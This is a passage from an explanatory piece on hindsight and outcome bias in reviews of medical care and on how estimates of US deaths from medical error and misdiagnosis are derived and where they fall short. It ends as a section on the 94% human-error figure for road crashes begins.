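Reviewers who follow all five steps still know, before they open a record, that the patient died. This knowledge can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once you know it happened, and outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly.

Suppose a doctor sends home a patient with mild chest pain, knowing there is a one in 200 chance of a heart attack, and the patient dies. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the risk must have looked more like one in 20. A reviewer with outcome bias accepts the one in 200 but still judges the decision more harshly than if the patient had lived.

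### The original experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff asked students in Israel to read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and to estimate the probability of four possible endings. One group got no ending, and four other groups each got a different ending, presented as the true one. Students who got no ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning and the Gurkas 21%. Those who read that the British had won gave them 57%, and those who read that the Gurkas had won gave them 38%. Students who were given an ending rated it as more probable than the group without one did in all 24 comparisons, by about 11 percentage points on average.

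FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication with 890 people and two failed ones.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ruled out hindsight bias by stating the odds. Twenty students read about a man with heart trouble whose doctor chose a bypass operation. The operation would raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), they rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when he died from it. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller.

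Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one version. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Only 44 people said the outcome shouldn't count, and even they gave higher scores after a success.

Taking the outcome into account is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, and medical records leave a lot out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients get poor care and 20% of them die, while 10% of the other 900 die. Of the 110 patients who die, 20 had poor care, so someone who knew only that a patient had died would be right to raise the estimated chance of poor care from 10% to 18%. A reviewer who has read a full record already has most of the evidence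 about the care, so the death should change the estimate less.

### Caplan's paired anesthesia cases

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether doctors make the same mistake. They took 21 cases in which a patient was harmed under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, switching the injury from temporary to permanent or the reverse and changing nothing else. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. According to Cooper, in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, each reviewer saw only one version of any case.

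When the injury changed from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When it changed from permanent to temporary, the share rose by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. It appeared in both directions, so it can't have come from the invented endings being less believable than the real ones.

*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), a summary on PSNet, the patient safety site of the US health agency AHRQ, describes care as about 30% more likely to be judged substandard after a severe outcome. But the published figures are percentage points, so the relative change could be much larger. For example, if "appropriate" ratings fell from 70% to 39%, the share of other ratings would roughly double, from 30% to 61%.

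The experiment had no version without an injury and no version without an ending, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from harshness about permanent injuries and how much from leniency about temporary ones.

### Surveys in which the outcome hardly mattered

Surveys of doctors in Iowa, published in 2002, had a different result. Researchers sent summaries of malpractice cases to randomly chosen doctors and asked whether the patient should have seen a specialist. Three summaries described closed cases, and three were altered versions of those. The share of doctors who favored a referral barely changed when the researchers altered what happened to the patient, but it changed substantially when they altered the patient's presentation (the symptoms and findings at the time). In the three closed cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of the primary care doctors disagreed with the defendant's decision, so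 they weren't simply being kind to a colleague.

The questions doctors were asked may explain much of the difference. Doctors make referral decisions all the time, so they can answer from habit. Whether someone else's care was "appropriate" is a vaguer question, so knowing the outcome can influence the answer more.

The Iowa doctors also read quotes from expert witnesses on both sides. Baron and Hershey suggest that a bad outcome affects how people judge a decision partly by drawing attention to the arguments against it, so seeing both sides may have weakened the effect. Chance could also have played a part, since the Iowa study had only three altered cases and six of Caplan's 21 pairs showed no significant effect.

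### Later tests with emergency doctors

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, added the neutral version that Caplan's experiment lacked. They gave 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, four cases with a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The doctors rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been, so the study measured both biases. These are the results for three of the cases:

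| Case, and the quality of care it was written to show | Rated adequate, good outcome | Rated adequate, no outcome given | Rated adequate, bad outcome | Estimated risk, no outcome given | Estimated risk, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 88% | 84% | 44% | 15% | 32% |
| Trauma, below average | 43% | 31% | 9% | 32% | 44% |
| Chest pain, poor | 24% | 8% | 5% | 49% | 62% |

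In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome changed the majority view of the care from acceptable to unacceptable. In the chest pain case, the good outcome had the larger effect, tripling the share of doctors who called poor care adequate. Reviewing only deaths can therefore make care look worse than it was, and reviewing only survivors can hide errors.

In the fourth case, a headache patient who received excellent care, the outcome made no difference. Plaum and colleagues took all four cases from the American experiment *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (2011), and they report that its results were similar to theirs. The St Emlyn's blog post *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* describes a separate test in which clinicians did judge the care of a headache patient more harshly when the patient died. In that test, the outcome had no effect on how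 clinicians judged a chest pain case, and senior clinicians were as biased as junior ones.

None of these experiments had participants judge whether better care would have prevented a death, and hindsight could bias that judgment in either direction. A reviewer who thinks that anyone should have seen a blood clot coming will call the death preventable. But hindsight also makes a known outcome seem inevitable, which is why Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", and a reviewer who thinks a death was inevitable will call it unpreventable. Hindsight seems more likely to make a death look preventable when the record shows an obvious missed step, and unpreventable when the patient was very ill.

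### Old scans and the errors found on them

Radiologists can study hindsight more directly because a reviewer can look at the same scan the first reader saw. A tumor that nobody reported is often visible once the reviewer knows where to look.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites an error rate of 3–5% in daily practice and an average of 30% when radiologists look back at old scans. Much of that gap could come from different denominators rather than from hindsight. According to RSNA's *Human Error In Radiology*, an early researcher found that experienced radiologists missed important findings in about 30% of chest X-rays that showed disease. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays show disease and a radiologist misses it in 30 of them, the error rate without any hindsight is 30% of the abnormal X-rays but 3% of all X-rays.

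Brady also lists studies that start from patients who turned out to have cancer:

| Published figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 3–5% wrong | All scans that radiologists report in daily practice |
| About 30% missed | Chest X-rays that show disease |
| 19% missed | Lung cancers diagnosed on a chest X-ray |
| 90% visible in retrospect | Lung cancers that X-ray screening later detected |

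The last two rows include only people who had cancer, so they can't show how often radiologists are wrong in routine work. "Visible in retrospect" is also a much easier standard to meet than "a competent radiologist would have reported it".

To isolate the effect of hindsight, researchers need to have the same scans read with and without knowledge of the cancer. Harvey and colleagues did this in *Previous mammograms in patients with impalpable breast-carcinoma* (1993), using earlier mammograms from 73 women whose breast cancer was found on a later one. Reviewers who didn't know about the cancer saw signs of it in 30 women (41%). Reviewers who had both mammograms side by side saw signs in another 25, bringing the total to 55 (75%). Harvey and colleagues caution that many of the extra signs were only slight differences between the breasts, and that overlooking them was not necessarily an error.

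Knowing that a patient later had cancer can lead reviewers to count more misses, even if they don't see the later scan. *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) describes a review of 59 interval cancers, which are breast cancers that appear between screening rounds. Radiologists classed 25–27% of the cancers as missed when they read only these women's earlier mammograms, but 12–15% when those mammograms were mixed with 416 others, most of them normal. A reader who knows that every woman in the set later had cancer has good reason to flag faint marks. In the mixed set, flagging faint marks also produces false alarms, and readers wrongly flagged 3–11% of the normal mammograms.

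News reports can easily leave out these details. In *True and Missed Interval Cancer in Organized Mammographic Screening* (Hovda, Hoff and colleagues, 2021), radiologists reviewed Norwegian interval cancers together, with the later mammograms in front of them. Radiology Business reported in *Radiologists miss 24% of interval breast cancers they could have caught* that they judged 246 of 1,010 cancers missed, which is 24% of interval cancers, not of all cancers or all mammograms. If an AI system reads the old mammograms without the later ones, the fair comparison is with a radiologist who reads them the same way.

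### Why more reviewers don't solve the problem

Suppose better care would have given a patient a 20% chance of survival, and knowing about the death makes every reviewer add 15 points. Individual ratings also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With k independent reviewers:

average rating = 20 + 15 ± 25 ÷ √k

One reviewer gives 35 ± 25, and 25 reviewers give 35 ± 5. The larger panel's estimate is more precise, but it is still 15 points too high.

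*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) shows this with real scans. Six radiologists reviewed the same 231 interval cancers in four ways:

| Review | Cancers classed as missed |
|---|---|
| Individual, without knowing about the cancer | 46 (19.9%) |
| Paired, without knowing about the cancer | 54 (23.4%) |
| Individual, knowing about the cancer | 83 (35.9%) |
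| Consensus, knowing about the cancer | 78 (33.8%) |

Reaching a consensus lowered the informed figure by only two points, while hiding the cancer from individual reviewers lowered it by 16.

Shared bias can make reviewers look more reliable. Cooper reports that pairs of reviewers agreed fairly well about the care in malpractice claims involving permanent injuries, but only slightly when the injuries were temporary. The better agreement may have come from a shared tendency to condemn care after a permanent injury.

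### Hiding the outcome and adding survivors

The most direct remedy is to show reviewers the record only up to the decision they are judging. Someone has to edit every record, because later notes and test orders often reveal what happened. Removing this information also hides some real errors, such as a surgeon's slip that nobody noticed until the patient bled.

Reviewers need to know that a patient died to judge whether better care would have prevented the death. Researchers could split the work between two groups. The first would judge the care without knowing the outcome, and the second would judge only whether the faults the first group found caused the death. This stops reviewers from finding extra faults because the patient died, although the second group could still have hindsight bias.

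If the review includes records of patients who survived, reviewers can't assume a bad outcome. Those records also show how often the same faults occur without killing anyone. If staff skipped a step in 30% of patients who died and 28% of similar patients who survived, a skipped step in a dead patient's record is weak evidence that it caused the death.

Finding similar patients is the hard part. Cooper describes a British inquiry into deaths after surgery that tried to collect survivors for comparison from each surgeon's first operation of the day. Its organizers realized too late that many surgeons schedule their simpler cases first.

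### Judging the decision at the time

Reviewers can also judge a decision by what the doctor knew when making it. Henriksen and Kaplan, in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, warn against investigations anchored to the outcome. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court that applied a similar principle to radiology. It held that a radiologist can take reasonable care and still miss something the average radiologist would have found.

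Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is probably not enough. Fischhoff asked a second group of students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. The reviewers in the sepsis study by Rhee and colleagues were also supposed to set hindsight aside, but they knew how every case had ended.

A better method might be to reveal the record one stage at a time and have reviewers write down what they would do next. Like the Iowa referral question, this asks doctors for a decision they are used to making, and it records their answer before they can learn the outcome.

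### Estimating the bias with a subsample

If a study is too large to mask every record, researchers can measure the bias in a random part of it by changing the outcome, as Caplan did. Suppose reviewers who know that the patients died judge the care poor in 300 of 1,000 deaths, or 30%. The researchers choose 200 of those records at random and prepare two versions of each. One reports the death, and the other stops just before it. Different doctors review the two versions, with these invented results:

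| | Poor care, outcome hidden | Acceptable care, outcome hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor care, death reported | 30 | 34 | 64 |
| Acceptable care, death reported | 10 | 126 | 136 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Reporting the death raises the number of "poor" verdicts from 40 to 64:

estimated bias = (64 − 40) ÷ 200 = 12 percentage points

adjusted rate = 30% − 12 points = 18%

The uncertainty depends on the 44 records that got different verdicts:

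standard error = √(34 + 10 − 24² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 3.2 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the bias is therefore about 6 to 18 points. Counting only that uncertainty, the adjusted rate could be from 12% to 24%. Suppose reviewers who don't know the outcomes judge an AI system's decisions poor in 22% of similar cases. That rate is lower than the staff's unadjusted 30% and higher than their adjusted 18%, but the interval is too wide to settle whether the AI or the staff did better.

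The second version should stop before the outcome rather than include the patient's recovery. A good outcome can make reviewers too lenient, as the Dutch chest pain case shows, so comparing against recovered patients could overcorrect.

Researchers also can't borrow the correction from another study. Subtracting Caplan's 31 points from the 3.6% of English hospital deaths that reviewers judged preventable would give a negative number of deaths. A ratio doesn't transfer well either. In the Dutch experiment, disclosing a bad outcome rather than none raised the share of "inadequate" ratings from 16% to 56% in the abdominal pain case (a factor of 3.5), but only from 69% to 91% in the trauma case (a factor of 1.3). A study that includes both staff and an AI system needs a separate subsample for each, because reviewers may react differently to a death when they think a machine was involved.

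## Scaling a sample up to a national death toll

Hiding outcomes and adding reviewers can improve the rate that a study finds, but people who argue about AI mostly quote national totals. Researchers usually reach a total by extrapolation, which means applying a rate found in a sample to a larger or different population:

national deaths = (deaths in the sample ÷ admissions in the sample) × admissions in the country

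US hospitals have about 35.4 million admissions a year, so each death in a sample of 795 admissions adds nearly 45,000 deaths to the estimated national total, roughly as many as occur on US roads in a year.

### The Institute of Medicine's 44,000 to 98,000

The Institute of Medicine did no new research for its 1999 estimate. Its committee took the higher figure from the Harvard study of New York hospitals in 1984, and the lower one from a study of about 15,000 records in Utah and Colorado in 1992. James (2013), in *A New, Evidence-based Estimate of Patient Harms Associated with Hospital Care*, sets out the arithmetic behind the higher figure:

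33.6 million admissions × 3.7% with an adverse event × 58% of those due to error × 13.6% fatal = about 98,000

The share due to error is the least certain of these numbers. Leape, who helped run the Harvard study, argued in 1993 that 78% of the deaths from medical care were preventable. In *Medical error*, the BMJ analysis that produced the figure of 251,454, Makary and Daniel (2016) point out that this would mean about 140,000 deaths a year.

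In *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, Sox and Woloshin went back to the committee's sources. They confirmed that 2.9% to 3.7% of admissions involved an adverse event. They found less support for the claim that about half of these events were preventable, and they could not confirm the number of deaths. Their criticism shows that the Institute had little evidence that the true number lay within its range, not that the total was too high.

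Other critics thought the estimate was too high. McDonald and colleagues argued in 2000 that many of the patients would have died anyway. To estimate how many, they used the death rate among all patients whose records contained one of the Harvard study's 18 warning signs. Leape replied in *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated* that one of the 18 signs was death. Choosing the comparison group partly because its members died gives it a high death rate, which makes deaths among injured patients look normal.

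Leape had also reread the deaths that reviewers blamed on negligence, which were 88% of those they attributed to error. In 14% of these cases, the patient was already severely ill and the error tipped the balance. In the other 86%, Leape considered the error a major factor, as when nobody recognized a patient's ruptured spleen. This is useful evidence, but Leape was judging his own study's cases and knew how they had ended. He accepted that hindsight bias may have inflated the count.

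He gave three reasons for thinking that the Institute's total was, if anything, too low. Reviewers can't find errors that nobody wrote down. The studies left out injuries from care outside hospitals, where more than half of surgery took place. More detailed research usually finds more harm. In one such study, 14% to 27% of deaths from heart attack, pneumonia and stroke were preventable. Those conditions caused 36% of hospital deaths, so preventable deaths from them alone would make up 5% to 10% of all hospital deaths. With 715,000 hospital deaths a year, that would be about 36,000 to 69,000, which fits the Institute's range.

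Leape also thought reviewers were unlikely to find adverse events that didn't exist. That may be true of the injuries, but the estimated number of deaths also depends on whether each injury was preventable and whether it killed the patient, and reviewers often disagree about both.

### How Makary and Daniel reached 251,454

Makary and Daniel did not review any records either. They calculated a rate of preventable deaths from each of four sources published after the Institute's report, then averaged the rates. One source was HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings. The others were a 2010 report by HHS OIG, the trigger-tool comparison by Classen and colleagues, and a study of ten North Carolina hospitals, *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (2010). The table shows their numbers as printed.

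| Source | Admissions | Deaths | Share of events treated as preventable | Preventable deaths as a share of admissions | Scaled to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthGrades, Medicare patients | 37,000,000 | 389,576 | 100% | 0.71% | 251,454 |
| HHS OIG, Medicare patients | 838 | 12 | 44% | 0.62% | 219,579 |
| Classen and colleagues, three hospitals | 795 | 9 | 100% | 1.13% | 400,201 |
| North Carolina, ten hospitals | 2,341 | 14 | 63% | 0.38% | 134,581 |

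The rest is simple arithmetic:

(0.71% + 0.62% + 1.13% + 0.38%) ÷ 4 = 0.71%

0.71% × 35,416,020 admissions = 251,454

All four sources have equal weight, so nine deaths at three hospitals count as much as 37 million Medicare admissions. Leaving out those three hospitals would lower the estimated death toll to about 202,000.

Makary and Daniel admit that their assumptions may limit the figure's accuracy, but they believe it is too low because it covers only hospital deaths and documented errors. They mainly call for better data, and suggest that death certificates ask whether a preventable complication of care contributed to the death.

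### Did they copy the numbers correctly?

Rheumatology Republic's *No, medical errors aren't 3rd top cause of US deaths* says several numbers in the BMJ table don't match the original papers. The mismatches are real, but only one affects the total.

Classen and colleagues first reported nine fatal adverse events and later published a correction lowering the number to eight. Makary and Daniel used the original nine. With eight, their total would be about 240,500.

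In North Carolina, reviewers found 14 harms that caused or contributed to a death, and considered nine of them preventable. The BMJ table wrongly lists all 14 under a heading for preventable deaths, but the rate beside that figure, 0.38%, is correct for nine deaths in 2,341 admissions. Stanford Children's Health also blurred the distinction in a press release, attributing all 14 deaths "in whole or in part to medical errors".

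Rheumatology Republic could not find 389,576 in the HealthGrades report, which attributes 263,864 deaths over three years to safety incidents. Dividing 263,864 by 37 million gives the 0.71% that Makary and Daniel used, so the mistake did not affect their average.

About nine of the 795 patients in Classen's three hospitals died of any cause, so a rate of 1.13% would mean that medical error caused every death in the sample. But the paper also reports that 2.36% of patients with an adverse event died, compared with 0.56% of the others, which implies that about six of the nine had suffered an adverse event. The eight fatal events therefore probably include some patients more than once. Counting six deaths would lower Makary and Daniel's total to about 218,000.

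### Why chance explains little of the gap

Shojania and Dixon-Woods object to extrapolating from 14 or fewer deaths to hundreds of thousands. The samples are small. Taken alone, nine deaths in 795 admissions are compatible with anything from about 180,000 to 760,000 deaths nationally.

Together, the three record reviews include 35 deaths in 3,974 admissions. The 95% interval is about 24 to 49 deaths, which scales up to between 214,000 and 437,000 a year before any allowance for preventability. If the Yale meta-analysis's total of 22,165 preventable deaths were right, 3,974 typical admissions should include two or three preventable deaths. Makary and Daniel's assumptions imply about 23. Chance can't plausibly account for that difference, and larger samples analyzed in the same way would probably produce a similar total with a narrower margin of error. Most of the gap comes from which deaths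 Makary and Daniel counted and which patients they applied the resulting rate to.

The three record reviews used a harm scale whose top category covers events that may have contributed to a death as well as those that caused one. Shojania and Dixon-Woods give the example of a patient whose organs are failing because of sepsis. Staff give him an antibiotic despite a known allergy, and he gets a rash. They change the drug, and a week later he dies of organ failure. The rash was a preventable adverse event, but it probably didn't kill him. The reviews had no stated method for separating such cases from deaths caused by error. In Hogan's first English study, counting every death to which a problem in care contributed would have overstated preventable deaths by a factor of two and a half.

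Some of the deaths in these samples were clearly due to error. HHS OIG describes a patient with muscular dystrophy who came to hospital with signs of respiratory failure. Staff gave the patient a drug known to suppress breathing, and the patient died.

Classen and colleagues did not judge which adverse events were preventable, because they believed that all of them may ultimately be. Preventing them all is a reasonable goal for a hospital, but a count that includes every event does not measure how many deaths better care would prevent today. Applying the preventable shares from the other two reviews, 44% or 63%, to Classen's corrected count and to the HealthGrades count would lower the national total to between 155,000 and 184,000 deaths.

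Even those percentages may be wrong for deaths, because they describe all the injuries that reviewers found, including temporary ones. James thinks most of the 12 deaths in the HHS OIG report were preventable. In the Massachusetts research described earlier, reviewers thought only one of seven deaths was preventable.

HHS OIG estimated that adverse events contributed to the deaths of 15,000 Medicare patients in a month, or 180,000 a year. If 44% of those deaths were preventable, the total would be about 79,000. The BMJ table gives 219,579 from the same data because it applies the Medicare rate to every hospital admission in the country. The other 140,000 deaths come from assuming that children, younger adults and newborns die from errors as often as Medicare patients do. Shojania and Dixon-Woods point out that live birth is the most common reason for a hospital stay, accounting for about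 10% of stays.

The true death toll for all ages must be higher than the Medicare number because errors also kill younger patients. If younger patients died from errors at a quarter of the Medicare rate, the toll would rise by about 35,000, to roughly 114,000.

HealthGrades used discharge codes to find patients with certain complications, and estimated that the complications caused 81% of the deaths among them. But patients who are already close to death are more likely to develop complications. In one analysis that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite, patients who caught the gut infection *Clostridium difficile* had an 8.0% risk of death before they caught it, compared with 1.8% for patients who never did. A method that doesn't fully adjust for this difference will count some deaths caused by the original illness as deaths caused by the infection.

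A newer US sample makes a rate of 0.71% hard to believe. At that rate, the 2,809 Massachusetts admissions in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* should have included about 20 preventable deaths, but reviewers found one. Allowing for chance, one death in this sample is consistent with up to about 70,000 deaths a year nationally, which helps to rule out higher estimates. Massachusetts hospitals may be safer than the national average, but they would have to be several times safer to reconcile the two results.

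### James, Kavanagh and the harm that records miss

The main argument for a higher total is that medical records leave out many errors. James, who runs the advocacy group Patient Safety America, used the same three record reviews as Makary and Daniel and added a smaller HHS OIG pilot. Together they had 38 deaths in 4,252 records:

34.4 million admissions × 0.89% with a fatal adverse event × 69% preventable = about 210,000

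James then doubled this figure to allow for errors that records or reviewers miss, and added 20,000 deaths from diagnostic errors in hospital. The total, 440,000, is the basis for the paper's estimate of more than 400,000. Makary and Daniel cite James's result in support of their own, but the two estimates share most of their data, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The doubling relies largely on a Massachusetts study of 998 patients. Reviewers found 11 serious preventable events in the patients' records. Interviews 6 to 12 months after discharge revealed another 21, nine of which had happened after the patient went home. The total was therefore about three times what the records showed, and James regarded doubling as a cautious adjustment.

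This is good evidence that records miss serious injuries, but little evidence about missed deaths, because the patients interviewed six months after leaving hospital had all survived. The events they reported were mostly wound infections, drug reactions, blood clots and surgical injuries. A death always appears in the record, even if the error behind it doesn't, so reviewers at least know which cases to examine closely.

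James also cites a survey in which nearly two-thirds of cardiologists admitted they had recently refused to report a serious error they knew about. Errors that doctors conceal from their hospitals may well be missing from the records. Reviewers also rarely notice when doctors fail to follow a guideline. James mentions an estimate that 100,000 heart failure patients a year died early in the late 1990s because they did not receive beta-blockers, a common heart drug. A search for injuries during a hospital stay would miss most of these deaths.

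Kavanagh similarly calculated 163,156 preventable deaths a year from the two studies he considered most rigorous, then raised the figure to about 200,000 to allow for diagnostic errors, missed events and deaths after discharge, according to NKyTribune's *Study analysis of hospital safety estimates more than 200,000 preventable facility-related deaths*. Critics say that such samples contain older and sicker patients. He replies that the studies leave out the deaths he added, so their totals are more likely to be too low. He also says that hospitals should have to produce better data.

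Kavanagh is right that the errors run in both directions, but they cancel out only if they are about the same size. His allowance for missing deaths raises the total by less than a quarter, while applying Medicare's rate to all patients nearly tripled the HHS OIG figure, from 79,000 to 219,579.

Shojania and Dixon-Woods accept part of the argument about missing errors. Shojania has estimated from autopsies that about 5% of US hospital deaths involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome. If all of these deaths were preventable and reviewers had found none of them, adding them to the 3.6% that English reviewers judged preventable would give 8.6% of hospital deaths, or about 61,000 a year. That is well above the 25,000 implied by 3.6% alone, but within the Institute of Medicine's range.

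### Comparing the totals with all hospital deaths

Dividing each estimate by the number of people who die in hospital is a quick check on whether it is plausible. This table uses the 2010 figure of 715,000 hospital deaths a year. Somewhat more people died in hospital in 2000, so the shares for older estimates are slightly too large.

| Estimate | Deaths a year | Share of hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|
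| Institute of Medicine, lower | 44,000 | 6% |
| Institute of Medicine, higher | 98,000 | 14% |
| Kavanagh, before additions | 163,156 | 23% |
| HealthGrades | 195,000 | 27% |
| James, before additions | 210,000 | 29% |
| Makary and Daniel | 251,454 | 35% |
| Classen's uncorrected rate, scaled up | 400,201 | 56% |
| James, after additions | 440,000 | 62% |

If Makary and Daniel are right, errors cause more than one in three deaths in US hospitals. That would mean reviewers had missed about nine in ten preventable deaths. Kavanagh's total would also mean they had missed most of them. James's final figure is hard to believe, even though it includes some people who die after going home and so doesn't mean that 62% of hospital deaths are preventable.

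The check is reliable only if its inputs are correct. Shojania and Dixon-Woods say HealthGrades' estimate implies that over half of all hospital deaths were preventable, because they treat 389,576 as a yearly figure. Makary and Daniel's text puts HealthGrades' estimate at about 195,000 a year, which would be roughly a quarter of hospital deaths. That share is still implausibly high, but it is about half what the criticism suggests.

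Ranking medical error as the third leading cause of death can also count deaths twice, because official rankings assign each death one underlying cause. Makary and Daniel describe a transplant patient who bled to death after a needle grazed her liver during a test. Her death certificate gave a cardiovascular cause, so official statistics would count her under heart and circulatory disease, and Makary and Daniel's ranking would count her again under medical error. Diabetes would also rank higher if it were credited with every death from heart disease, stroke or kidney failure in which it played a part.

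### From 13.7 million illnesses to 371,000 deaths

The figure of 400,000 deaths from misdiagnosis that Pearl uses is probably rounded from an estimate by Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*. They started with the number of people who get dangerous diseases, not with a sample of hospital stays, and then estimated how often doctors miss each disease and how often those patients come to serious harm.

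Stroke shows how the method works. The United States had about 952,000 strokes a year. Earlier studies suggested that doctors initially miss 17.5% of them, or about 166,000. The researchers estimated that 9.8% of all stroke patients, or about 94,000 people, are misdiagnosed and then permanently disabled or killed.

They did the same for 14 other diseases, including sepsis, lung cancer and heart attack. The miss rates ranged from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62% for spinal abscesses. They then added the less common vascular diseases, infections and cancers, for a total of 13.7 million cases a year. Earlier research had found that these three groups account for 75.8% of serious harm from misdiagnosis, so dividing by 0.758 gives an estimate for all diseases:

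13.7 million cases × 4.4% seriously harmed = about 603,000

603,000 ÷ 0.758 = about 795,000 people seriously harmed

795,000 × 46.7% who die = about 371,000 deaths

The other 424,000 people are permanently disabled. The researchers give a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000 for deaths and disabilities combined. If 46.7% of the people harmed die at both ends of that range, the range for deaths is about 279,000 to 478,000.

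The estimate also depends on how many illnesses the researchers counted per hospital stay. They counted both the main diagnosis and the first secondary one, since doctors can miss either. A patient with pneumonia that led to sepsis could count as two cases. Using only the main diagnosis reduced the total to 549,000 serious harms, including about 256,000 deaths.

About half of the 795,000 comes from the 15 named diseases. The rest comes from diseases for which the researchers had no separate miss rates. They assumed that doctors miss the less common vascular diseases, infections and cancers as often, on average, as the five main diseases in the same group.

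### How well does the misdiagnosis estimate hold up?

Newman-Toker and colleagues checked their estimates in several ways. Adding up errors by setting (hospitals, emergency departments and clinics) instead of by disease gave about 855,000 serious harms, with a range of 490,000 to 1,659,000. Their estimate of about 105,000 deaths from misdiagnosis in hospital inpatients compared with about 82,000 based on autopsy studies, with a range of 51,000 to 128,000, and about 72,000 based on reviews of adverse events. Twenty-four medical specialists considered the final numbers for the diseases in their fields credible.

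The check by setting is not fully independent of the disease-based total. Both use a 2022 review of emergency diagnosis that Newman-Toker also led, for AHRQ, a US health agency. The review supplied the miss rates for five of the 15 diseases, including stroke and sepsis, and data for the emergency departments in the check. If it overstated how often emergency doctors miss these diseases, both totals could be too high.

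The hospital figures can also be compared with Auerbach's more recent review of seriously ill patients at 29 academic medical centers, where a diagnostic error contributed to about one death in 15. At that rate, diagnostic errors would contribute to about 46,000 of 715,000 hospital deaths a year, less than half of 105,000. This comparison is rough too, because academic centers aren't typical hospitals.

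A more basic difficulty is that the researchers count patients whose disease doctors missed and who then suffered serious harm from it, whether or not the delay caused the harm. Suppose doctors initially miss 1,000 strokes, and 560 of those patients die or become disabled. If 400 of them would have done so even with a prompt diagnosis, the delay harmed 160 people, but the researchers would count 560. In the study of emergency patients described earlier, counting this way would have overstated deaths from diagnostic error about twentyfold.

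The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how many of these deaths are preventable. They argue that many probably are, because a correct first diagnosis is associated with roughly one-fifth the risk of death or disability from some strokes and about half the risk from a ruptured abdominal aneurysm. If prompt diagnosis caused all of that reduction, it would prevent 80% of the harm from those missed strokes and 50% from the missed aneurysms. But some of the reduction could reflect differences between the patients doctors diagnose correctly and those they don't.

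In five studies, 374 of 1,216 missed diagnoses led to serious harm, or about 31%. The national total of serious harms is close to 31% of the estimated 2.59 million missed diagnoses. If the true share were 20%, the total would be about 518,000. The researchers used malpractice claims to adjust the share for each disease, but say this does not change the national total.

The miss rates are more useful than the death toll for judging a diagnostic AI, because a developer can test whether a system misses fewer than 17.5% of strokes in similar patients. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that halving errors for the five most harmful diseases could prevent about 150,000 deaths and disabilities a year. But they warn that catching more disease by raising more false alarms shouldn't count as better diagnosis. Americans make over a billion healthcare visits a year, so a system that raised a false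 alarm at 1% of them would raise about ten million a year.

### Why the totals can't be added

As with Pearl's figures, adding the 371,000 deaths from misdiagnosis to the 251,454 from medical error would count some people twice. Leape's examples from the Harvard study include the death from a ruptured spleen that nobody recognized. James's 440,000 includes 20,000 deaths from diagnostic errors, and Kavanagh's 200,000 also allows for them.

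If both totals were correct, the combined number would be:

deaths from either = deaths from misdiagnosis + deaths from other counted errors − deaths in both groups

Nobody has measured the overlap between the two totals. If the larger total already included every death in the smaller one, the combined number would be 371,000. With no overlap, it would be about 622,000. Newman-Toker and colleagues say older estimates systematically undercount diagnostic errors, which suggests the overlap could be small. But the two totals also cover different settings and define a death from error differently, so their sum wouldn't be reliable even with a good estimate of the overlap.

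Hogan's study includes a woman with ovarian cancer whose death researchers could reasonably count under delayed cancer diagnosis, a missed blood clot, or a failure to prevent clots. But a patient "can only die once", as Shojania and Dixon-Woods put it, so adding up the deaths linked to each type of error will count some deaths more than once and give too high a total.

Companies that sell AI tools can make the same mistake when they count lives saved. Suppose one tool would have recognized this woman's clot, and another would have reminded staff to prevent it. Each company could fairly count her among the patients its product might save. A hospital that bought both tools and added their projected benefits would expect to save two lives instead of one.

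## Building the human baseline for driving

Drivers' mistakes are easier to count than doctors' because crashes are hard to miss and police file reports on many of them. Governments also estimate how many miles people drive, so researchers can calculate crash rates, though the most quoted statistic about human error on the road isn't a rate.

### Where the 94% comes from

The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, and the agency weighted the results to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), investigators normally gave each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events leading to the crash. They assigned that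 reason to the driver in 94% of crashes (plus or minus 2.2 points), to the vehicle in about 2%, and to the environment in about 2%. The reason was unknown in the rest.

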